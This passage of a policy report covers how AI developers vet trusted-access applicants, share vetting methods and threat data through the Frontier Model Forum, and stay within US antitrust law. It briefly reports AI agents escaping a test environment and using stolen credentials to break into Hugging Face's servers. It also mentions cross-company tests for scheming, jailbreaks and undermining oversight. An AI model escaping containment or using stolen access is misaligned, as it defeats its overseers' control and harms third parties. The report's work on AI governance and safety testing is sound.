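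Companies need to define error rates carefully. In the invented record, the developer received 48 applications, approved 31 and later learned that three of the 17 firms it refused were legitimate, so 18% of its refusals were mistaken. If the 30 approved firms with no known resale are counted as legitimate, the developer refused three of 33 legitimate applicants, or about 9%. A company that compared its own 9% with another's 18% could draw the wrong conclusion. Both figures are probably too low, because some legitimate firms will have accepted their refusal and gone elsewhere.

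The rate of wrongful admissions is harder to measure. The developer knows of one firm that resold its access, but it doesn't know how many others did so undetected, or how many of the firms it refused had bad intentions. It could estimate the rate by having its own staff submit false applications and counting how many get through. It shouldn't publish a high figure, because that would show attackers that the programme is easy to get into, but other companies could learn from it.

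A detection signal is a pattern that suggests misuse, such as requests arriving from two countries at once under one user's name. Sharing the pattern lets other companies look for it, but attackers who learn about it can avoid it. A general pattern is part of a practice, whereas one tied to a particular attacker belongs with threat information in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme.

Sharing the names of refused applicants is risky, even though they look like the most useful item on the list because another company could act on them immediately. At least three of these 17 firms were honest, and if the developer passed on all the names, every other company could wrongly refuse those firms too. Competitors that all refused the same firms might also have to explain themselves to a competition authority. The developer can share what it learned without naming the firm, for example that a certain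 kind of certificate is easy to forge. If it has evidence of a crime, it can report the firm to the police. It can also send an applicant's file to another company if the applicant gives permission.

### What sharing gains and what identical rules cost

One company's vetting matters to the others because an attacker can apply to all of them and needs only one to make a mistake. Suppose five companies offer similar models, and each wrongly admits a malicious applicant 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the attacker is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%. The attacker therefore gets in somewhere about 23% of the time.

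Now suppose that one of the five is careless and admits malicious applicants 30% of the time. The chance that all five refuse an attacker falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.70, or 57%, so the attacker gets into at least one 43% of the time. If the other four halve their own error rates to 2.5%, the attacker's chance falls only to 37%. If they instead teach the careless company to match their original 5% error rate, it falls to 23%. The careful companies therefore gain more from helping the weakest one than from perfecting their own checks, at least while its model is as useful to an attacker as theirs.

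These figures depend on the mistakes being independent, which they probably aren't. A forged certificate that deceives one reviewer is likely to deceive another. If the mistakes coincided completely, the attacker's chance would be that of the weakest company alone, 5% in the first case and 30% in the second. The real chance is probably between these figures and the independent ones. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance, since an attacker can learn from each refusal, and Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days.

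If all five companies adopted the best company's rule, they would also share its mistakes. Suppose each company wrongly refuses a legitimate researcher 10% of the time. If they judge independently, the probability that all five refuse the same researcher is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all apply one rule that gives the same answer everywhere, the probability is 1 in 10.

| | Attacker admitted by at least one company | Legitimate researcher refused by all five |
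|---|---|---|
| Five independent judgements | 23% | 0.001% |
| One identical rule | 5% | 10% |

The identical rule is better at keeping attackers out, so the choice depends partly on how many applicants of each kind there are. With 10 attackers and 10,000 legitimate researchers, the identical rule would keep out about 1.8 more attackers on average, but every company would reject 1,000 of the researchers instead of practically none, which is more than 500 researchers for each additional attacker kept out. That might be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it seems excessive for one that finds ordinary software bugs, because those researchers would have fixed many of the flaws that attackers look for.

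The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also too optimistic. A researcher with no employer or certificates will look doubtful to all five companies, even if they judge independently, and many people will give up before their fifth application.

Companies can end up with identical rules without agreeing to anything. If every company copied Anthropic's public list of documents, a small testing firm with no accreditation and an eight-month-old business registration would be refused by all of them. To avoid this, companies can share ways of checking evidence, such as how to recognise a forged certificate, while each decides what evidence to accept. Better checks could reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Each company could also break down its wrongful refusals by type of applicant, to show whether they were all excluding the same kinds of applicant.

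### Why a company might keep a useful method to itself

A game with two companies, A and B, partly explains why companies would need encouragement to share even if sharing makes everyone safer. Each has a vetting method that the other could use. A company loses 2 points by sharing its method, because of the staff time spent writing it up and the risk of a leak, and gains 5 points by receiving the other's.

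| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If company B shares its method, company A gets 3 points by sharing its own and 5 by withholding it. If B withholds, A loses 2 points by sharing and gets 0 by withholding. Either way, A does 2 points better by withholding, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared.

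The result can change if the companies meet repeatedly and have something new to share each time. Suppose both share until the other withholds, then never share again. Let *w* be how much a company values a point in the next round compared with a point now, so a *w* of 0.9 means the later point is worth 90% as much.

A company that keeps sharing gets 3 points in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A company that withholds gets 5 points once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when:

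3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5, which means that *w* ≥ 0.4.

The threshold of 0.4 is what a company loses by giving divided by what it gains by receiving, or 2/5. Making methods easier to write up lowers it, which is one argument for a one-page template. Doubts about whether there will be another round lower *w*, making the threshold harder to reach. A company that values next quarter at 90% of this one, but sees only a 40% chance that the exchange will last until then, has a *w* of 0.36 and will withhold. An exchange set up as a one-year trial could fail for this reason alone. A *w* above 0.4 makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if each company expects the other to withhold, both will withhold however much they value the future.

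Sharing can also benefit a company immediately, even if it gets nothing back from the other company. The calculation with five companies showed that a careless competitor leaves attackers a way in. An attacker who gets in that way may harm the careful company's customers, or cause a scandal that brings stricter rules for everyone. Suppose the improvement at B that results from A's sharing is worth *e* points to A. A loses 2 points by sharing now and gains *e*, so if *e* is more than 2, A should share regardless of what B does.

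A smaller benefit still helps. In the repeated game, the threshold becomes (2 − *e*)/5, so if B's improvement is worth 1 point to A, a *w* of 0.2 is enough. But *e* can be negative if B's better vetting takes customers from A. A loss of 1 point raises the threshold to 0.6, and with a loss of 3 or more, no *w* below 1 is high enough. Sharing should therefore be easiest for methods that prevent public disasters and hardest for methods that make a product more attractive, such as a way of approving honest customers in an hour.

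The numbers are invented, and the game leaves out much of what makes real exchanges difficult:

- The companies are equally good. In reality the best one gives the most and learns the least. If it receives only 2 points from each round, the threshold rises to 1, and the prospect of future rounds can't persuade it to share.
- Each company can see whether the other has shared. In reality a company can hand over an outdated or flattering account, and the receiver may take months to find out.
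- There are only two players. With five, a company can stay quiet and learn from the other four, and punishing it by ending the exchange would hurt everyone.
- A misunderstanding can't occur. Under the policy described above, one late document would end sharing for good, so a real exchange would need a more forgiving rule.
- The law, the public and the attackers play no part.

The game also treats each company as a single person. In practice, employees do the sharing, and they risk their own jobs while most of the benefit goes to the company and the public. An employee who can't tell what is allowed will often say nothing, even when the company would gain from the conversation.

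### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the limits on staff can become. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and two dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs.

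Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate an incident. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. He had also worked with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. These commitments went further than sharing practices, but they required the same kind of conversation between competitors.

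On 9 October, OpenAI said of three safety researchers it had fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

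Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They said the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had checked with his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

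Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. By the same account, she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

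OpenAI also suspected the three of passing information about model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of a September news article about a new OpenAI model design, and say the article undermined their own work.

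Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with both hiding a leak and ordinary caution about privacy. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. The most obvious disagreement is about the rules, which OpenAI calls clear and the researchers describe as still taking shape. If people this senior could misjudge those rules, or OpenAI could appear to change them afterwards, less experienced colleagues have good reason to avoid outsiders altogether. The researchers said this was already happening, and asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

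OpenAI has since written terms for outside assessors working inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards in this way. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with findings for both the company and the public.

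The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the pilot shows that this work continues. They had also feared narrower access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot fell short of the promise. This doesn't show that the dismissals caused the limits, since a company might begin cautiously for ordinary security reasons.

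An employee who wants to compare vetting methods with someone at another company needs written terms too, and a sorted record provides most of them. Larch's developer could name the staff who take part and clear in advance every item marked for sharing among companies. These staff would use a company channel that keeps their messages, which would protect both them and the developer if someone later alleged a leak. If they wanted to share anything not already cleared, a named manager would answer in writing within two working days. If the developer tightened the rules, the change would apply only to later conversations. These terms would cover the exchange of methods. Staff would need a separate, protected way to report safety concerns, because a manager whose approval was required could block the report.

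## Setting up an exchange between competing companies

Larch's developer now has a sorted record and staff who are allowed to discuss it. It still needs competitors that will prepare and discuss their own records, on terms they can all accept. The closest existing arrangement is the information-sharing agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the Forum's members agreed

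Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its mandate included secure channels for safety information from the start, but the members didn't sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that year, it also tried something simpler: notifying researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports. A new exchange could start this way too, because material a company already plans to publish should need much less legal review.

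Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a working jailbreak. Threats are attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation. Information about threats includes who is behind the attempts and how they operate. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

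A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes only, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Get better at detecting attackers, including by building profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Change its training to close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
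| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Inform its internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot misuse, odd behaviour or unauthorised access |
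| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

These limits matter most when a company warns others about a dangerous new ability in its model. The company also reveals that the ability is achievable, which could guide a competitor's research. Under the agreement, the competitor may use the warning to design tests and safeguards, but not to build a better product. A breach would be hard to prove, since researchers can't forget what they have read.

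The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes these systems only in outline. Its public accounts omit the text of the agreement, whether members can contribute anonymously, how long they may keep what they receive and what happens to a member that misuses it. Anyone hoping to copy the arrangement would have to ask the Forum about these points, which are probably among those that the lawyers took a long time to settle.

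### Whether the agreement covers access decisions

Suppose Larch's developer belonged to the Forum when it caught a security firm reselling access. It could report the reseller as a threat, and the other members could use the report to tighten their own vetting, because members are allowed to use shared information to inform their internal policies.

The agreement less clearly covers the developer's own vetting procedure, since even its known weakness is a flaw in how the company checks customers rather than in a model. A member can therefore learn through the agreement that its access rules need to change, but the agreement doesn't clearly let it ask what rules other members use.

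In practice, the Forum has already gone slightly beyond its three categories. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Guidance on how a model should respond to such prompts is close to an access decision, because it affects what an unvetted user can obtain.

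The Forum has also sorted sensitive information by audience before. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for the results of biological safety tests, which separates what companies should make public, share only with trusted experts and keep to themselves. The Forum could draw up a similar scheme for vetting methods.

Customer vetting doesn't seem to have been a priority for the Frontier Model Forum so far. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, none with vetting or trusted access in its title. One technical report did concern third-party assessments, so the Forum has paid more attention to outside evaluators than to customers.

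### Claimed results

The Frontier Model Forum called the results of its first year "promising" in May 2026. It said shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies and helped produce practical resources against misuse. It gave no figures and did not describe any specific improvement.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a description of a fixed jailbreak may help someone attack a model that still has the flaw. But the Forum could safely publish how many items members shared, how many of the six contributed, and how often a recipient changed something as a result. The number of contributors matters because 40 items from one company would suggest much less mutual sharing than 40 items spread across all six. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how active the exchange is.

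### Sharing information about copied models

The best-documented use of the exchange concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation*, published on 23 February 2026, covered outsiders who distil a developer's model covertly, often in breach of its terms. The Forum argued that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, which makes misuse easier. It also acknowledged that detection is difficult because each technique involved has innocent uses.

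Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It described the cooperation as rare and intended to stop Chinese competitors from gaining an edge.

The safety argument is sound, but the companies also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that distillation by researchers is largely seen as legitimate if they aren't trying to build commercial competitors. If missing safeguards were the only concern, it would matter less whether a distilled model was for sale.

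In the earlier game, each company gains from sharing information about copying even if it gets nothing back. When OpenAI tells Google which accounts are copying its model, Google can block them too, and a competitor of both companies loses a source of training data. Sharing a vetting method offers OpenAI a less certain return and might even help Google win customers from it. This would explain why companies readily exchanged information about copying while the Forum published nothing specifically on vetting.

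Another explanation is that the companies had already signed an agreement that covered sharing information about covert copying, while sharing vetting methods would have needed new terms. Even sharing information about copying raised legal doubts. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

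An exchange on access should probably begin with a problem that costs every member money. Resold accounts are a good candidate. They let unvetted people use powerful models, and the company loses customers who would otherwise have paid for their own access.

### Direct work between two companies

Two companies can avoid much of this process by dealing with each other directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming.

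Neither company's models did best on every test. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes.

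The comparison had limits. Each company knew its own models better, and a test developed on one company's models may not be fair to another's. The scenarios were artificial, and the companies had switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround the models. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.

The arrangement itself may be the most useful part for access governance, because each company had to treat a direct competitor as an access group and decide what it could safely allow. Both settled on API access with some safeguards relaxed, which was enough for each to find problems that the other could investigate. They learned about each other's models and tests, but not how the other vets customers.

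Two companies could test each other's vetting in the same way. With written permission from the other's management, each could submit 20 applications to the other's programme, half modelled on real firms and half containing forged evidence. Reviewers wouldn't know which applications were tests, and their company would cancel any access granted to test applicants before anyone used it. Each company would then learn which forgeries it had accepted and which applications modelled on real firms it had refused.

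Direct deals between two companies are quick to arrange, and each side can easily see whether the other has kept its promise. They become unwieldy as more companies take part: six companies would need 15 agreements to cover every pair. They also favour companies that already trust each other, and the careless company that most needs help may have no partner.

### Published reports

Publishing safety practices makes them available to everyone, including developers that no forum would admit. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that Forum members use or are researching, along with their known limitations. Outsiders can also compare published practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examined the published safety policies of twelve developers, which required no further cooperation from them.

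A similar report on vetting could list the evidence that companies accept and the problems they have had with it, but it would have to leave out how reviewers check that evidence. A joint report is also likely to lose detail as each company's lawyers remove what they dislike. "Some developers found identity checks insufficient" is much less helpful than an account of what one developer missed and how it found out.

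### A neutral body that pools data

A third party could instead collect confidential figures from several companies and return only the combined results. Combining figures would help most with rare events. In the invented record, resale by security firms fell from two cases in six months to one after Larch's developer introduced named users. If the new rule had made no difference, a fall at least that large would still have happened half the time.

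Now suppose that six companies made the same change and together saw 12 cases before it and 6 after. If the change had no effect, the chance of a fall at least that large would be about 12%. If they collected data for a year before and a year after the change and saw 24 cases and then 12, the chance would be about 3%. These figures assume similar numbers of customers in both periods and that cases occur independently. No single company could learn this much from its own records in a reasonable time.

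The companies would first have to use the same definitions when they count. In the earlier example, one programme could have a wrongful refusal rate of 9% or 18%, depending on the definition. The Forum has begun this kind of work for jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from November 2026, presents a common method for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of capabilities they cover, and how easy they are to use and to discover. The Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December. Anthropic had earlier worked on a draft severity scale with its Glasswing partners, so one company and its partners can start on a method before a wider group takes up the problem.

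An outside body can also compare companies without receiving their data. FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested four developers' safeguards and proposed a minimum standard based on defences already in use. Outsiders can't measure wrongful refusals or detected resale this way, because only the companies have the records.

These routes can work together. Two companies could try out a method, a neutral body could collect results from the companies that adopt it, and a published report could then make the findings available to everyone else. A standing forum is useful mainly because it saves the companies from negotiating new terms for each exchange.

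### Membership and the missing developers

The organisers of the exchange should settle its membership first, because what companies are willing to reveal will depend on who else belongs. The Frontier Model Forum admits companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Its *Our mission* requires a frontier model to outperform every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, so a developer a few months behind the leaders can qualify.

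Applicants must also show a record of safety. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page required them to support outside testing, have safety reviews that could delay a release, and acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks. These conditions protect the exchange from companies that might mishandle a working jailbreak. But they also tend to exclude careless companies, whose improvement protected everyone most in the earlier example.

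The Forum has six members, and many developers are not among them, including the developer of Grok and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere aren't members either, although all four had published safety policies by the time of METR's comparison. In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. Broader membership is possible for less sensitive work. For example, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that has proposed security guidelines, had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

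An exchange on access could have two groups of members. A small group would share detection signals and details of attacks. A larger group, open to any developer with a trusted access programme, would share records of practice after removing the most sensitive items. A company could join the larger group before it had a long safety record and move to the smaller one later.

### Scope, permitted use and anonymity

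The scope should be narrow enough for staff to know what belongs in it without asking a lawyer each time. "How companies check that a security firm is genuine, how often the check fails and what it costs" would be enough for the first year, whereas "access governance" is too broad. A short list of questions also helps companies favour "signal rather than volume", as Meserole recommends. The scope should leave out which customers a company plans to accept or refuse, because discussing this is risky under competition law.

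Permitted uses can follow the Forum's list, but the terms should also expressly forbid using vetting information in sales, pricing and recruitment, because it reveals more about a company's customers than details of a jailbreak do. The simplest protection is to send records only to named staff who work on vetting and misuse, so that a sales team can't use them by accident.

Anonymity makes it easier for companies to admit failures, but it is difficult to achieve among so few. Suppose the operator of an exchange tells six members that their average wrongful refusal rate is 9%. A member whose own rate is 4% can calculate that the other five average 10%, which reveals little about any one of them. If only two companies took part and the average were still 9%, that member could calculate the other's exact rate, 14%. Written accounts are harder to disguise, because a description of an unusual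 model or a well-known incident may identify the company that wrote it.

Anonymous reports also prevent readers from asking useful questions. A company that reads about a failed identity check will want to know which documents the attacker used and how long the review took. If the operator knows who wrote each report, it can relay questions and answers. This would take longer than a conversation, so members should be free to identify themselves whenever they prefer to talk directly.

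### Who runs the exchange, and what members owe

Member companies control the Frontier Model Forum through their representatives on its board, and their fees pay for its work. The companies therefore have reason to trust it with secrets, but outsiders have less reason to trust its account of how well the exchange is going. In 2024 the Forum promised on one of its pages that a global advisory board would inform its work, but the current version of the page no longer mentions one. Most members of the Forum's own board named in its annual report work in policy or public affairs, so an exchange on vetting would also need the people who read applications and investigate misuse.

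The operator shouldn't also punish members for what they reveal. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, which makes it easier for a member to describe a near miss. Members could find it harder to be this open with the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reported OpenAI's confirmation of the project in September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, and that it would set standards for testing, incident reports and outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

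Such an authority could spread good practice by requiring it. But if it could also penalise members, they would hesitate to report their failures to it, so a practice exchange should have separate staff and records. The authority might not reach the missing developers either. Its membership was still undecided in September, and the organisers didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, according to 李's Chinese summary of the plans, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

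Members also need to know what they must contribute. The Forum's 2024 criteria asked companies to take part in its activities and fund it for at least three years. The long commitment helps, as the repeated game showed. The Forum's revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year averages $500,000 per member, which is trivial for Google but could deter a small developer. Setting fees in proportion to each member's revenue would fix this.

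Sharing under the Forum's agreement is voluntary, so a company could pay its fee, read everything and send nothing. An exchange on access could require each member to send one completed record every quarter, with at least one known failure in it, and a short reply saying whether the member had tried anyone else's method. A company that missed one quarter would get a reminder, and one that missed two would stop receiving records until it caught up.

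Members can watch for early signs that one of these choices was wrong:

| Choice | Sign of failure | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Attackers whom members have blocked keep getting access at the same few outside companies | Offer those companies the checking methods without full membership |
| Scope | Staff send most items to lawyers, or members receive many items and act on none | Limit the next quarter to one question, such as how to detect resold accounts |
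| Permitted use | A member's sales staff mention something that came from the exchange | Suspend that member and check who received the record |
| Anonymity | Nobody reports a failure for six months, or members keep guessing who did | Have the operator merge several companies' failures into one account |
| Who runs it | Records that embarrass a powerful member arrive late or with details missing | Let someone whom no member employs decide what to circulate |
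| What members owe | One or two companies supply most of the records | Enforce the rule on missed quarters, and ask the silent members what is stopping them |

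## Keeping the exchange within competition law

Members of the exchange would be competitors who meet regularly to discuss how they choose their customers. US competition (antitrust) law lets competitors meet and learn from each other but limits what they may agree to. A court can infer an agreement from what they told each other and what they did next.

### How section 1 of the Sherman Act works

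Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover most business deals, because a firm that promises its goods to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, which need not be written down. If Larch's developer decides on its own to refuse applicants without a business registration, section 1 doesn't apply, however many firms this excludes. If competitors copy the rule, that alone isn't an agreement either. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a claim needs facts suggesting an agreement, beyond the companies' similar behaviour. A meeting shortly before the companies all changed their rules could be one such fact.

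The court then chooses a test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts typically condemn outright any agreement to fix prices, restrict output or divide markets. Lawyers call such agreements illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend them by showing that they had a good purpose or did little damage.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff usually has to show first that the agreement harmed competition, for example by leaving security firms with fewer models to choose from. The companies then try to show that it also helped competition, perhaps because better checks let them serve firms they used to turn away. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts sometimes shorten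 this process to a "quick look" when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and the DOJ can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general, private companies and individuals can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. Those who win normally receive three times their losses, so even a small loss per customer can justify a large lawsuit. If a million subscribers each proved a loss of $20, the defendants would owe them $60 million.

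### Why a safety motive may not be enough

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped engineers from quoting prices to clients who were still choosing an engineer. The Court rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public.

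This matters to AI companies because some of their safety arguments take the same form. If companies said they had all stopped selling to small security firms because competition for them was making vetting careless, their argument would be close to the engineers'. They would have a much better defence if they could say they had compared ways to detect forged certificates and each could now approve honest firms faster, because that would have improved what customers can buy.

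Antitrust experts disagree about how much room *Professional Engineers* leaves for safety agreements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. One respondent thought the case arguably prevents enforcers from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all, and worried that accepting safety as a justification would invite many other social goals. Another expected ordinary rule-of-reason analysis to handle legitimate cooperation, but noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive a legal challenge, and that companies avoid them mainly because they can't be sure of that.

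The disagreement matters less for an exchange about vetting than for an agreed slowdown, because the exchange can be useful without restricting anyone's sales. If it doesn't restrict sales, its members have no restraint to justify.

### Where access decisions could restrain trade

Felstead sorts the dangers into price fixing, limiting output, dividing markets and exchanging sensitive information. All of them can arise in access decisions.

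An agreement can limit output without mentioning quantities. Companies that agreed not to offer fine-tuning to the public, or to admit no more than 1,000 security firms each, would be limiting the supply of a product. Agreeing on a fee for identity checks would be price fixing, even if the companies spent all the money on better checks.

Companies could divide a market almost by accident. Suppose two companies save effort by having one vet applicants from hospitals and the other vet applicants from banks. This may widen access if each accepts the other's checks and remains free to sell to both groups. But if the first company stops selling to banks because it regards them as the other's customers, the two have divided the market.

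Sensitive information includes future prices, product strategies and data about particular customers. Felstead warns that exchanging it can help companies coordinate even without a formal agreement. For example, a company that learns its competitor will launch a cheaper tier in March can delay its own discount until then.

A joint refusal to deal, also called a group boycott, is the most obvious danger for companies that want to deny the same people access to their models. The US Supreme Court has treated some of these agreements more severely than others. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Court ruled that even if the copying was unlawful, a group of private companies could not use a boycott to stop it. AI companies that jointly cut off a suspected reseller could face the same objection.

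The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that such an expulsion wasn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. This ruling would give the leading AI developers little protection. If five of them refused access to a penetration-testing firm that needed a frontier model to keep its clients, the firm could argue that they controlled something it needed to compete.

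### One vetting problem at four strengths

Suppose Larch's developer and four competitors all receive applications from firms with forged testing certificates. Their responses could range from sharing information to withholding a model. US courts don't appear to have ruled on any of these responses for AI access, so the table gives their likely legal treatment.

| What the five companies do | Likely treatment | A safer version |
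|---|---|---|
| Compare vetting methods | Rule of reason, with low risk | Keep to past practice, and let each company decide what to adopt |
| Share the names of refused applicants | Rule of reason for the exchange itself, but higher risk, because a court could infer a joint refusal | Share the sign of forgery without the name, or share evidence of fraud through a third party |
| Agree to refuse the same applicants | High risk, and possibly illegal outright | Drop the agreement, and let each company review each applicant |
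| Agree to delay a release | Very high risk, and probably illegal outright | Let each company decide alone, or follow a legal requirement |

When the companies only compare methods, a court would ask what they revealed and whether they settled on a common rule. A company that says "We call the certificate's issuer, and this caught four forgeries last year" reveals little about its prices or plans. The risk rises if someone adds, "So we should all stop accepting that certificate." The others may have good reasons to stop, but each should decide after the meeting and write down its own reasons. If one company keeps accepting the certificate, nobody should press it to explain why.

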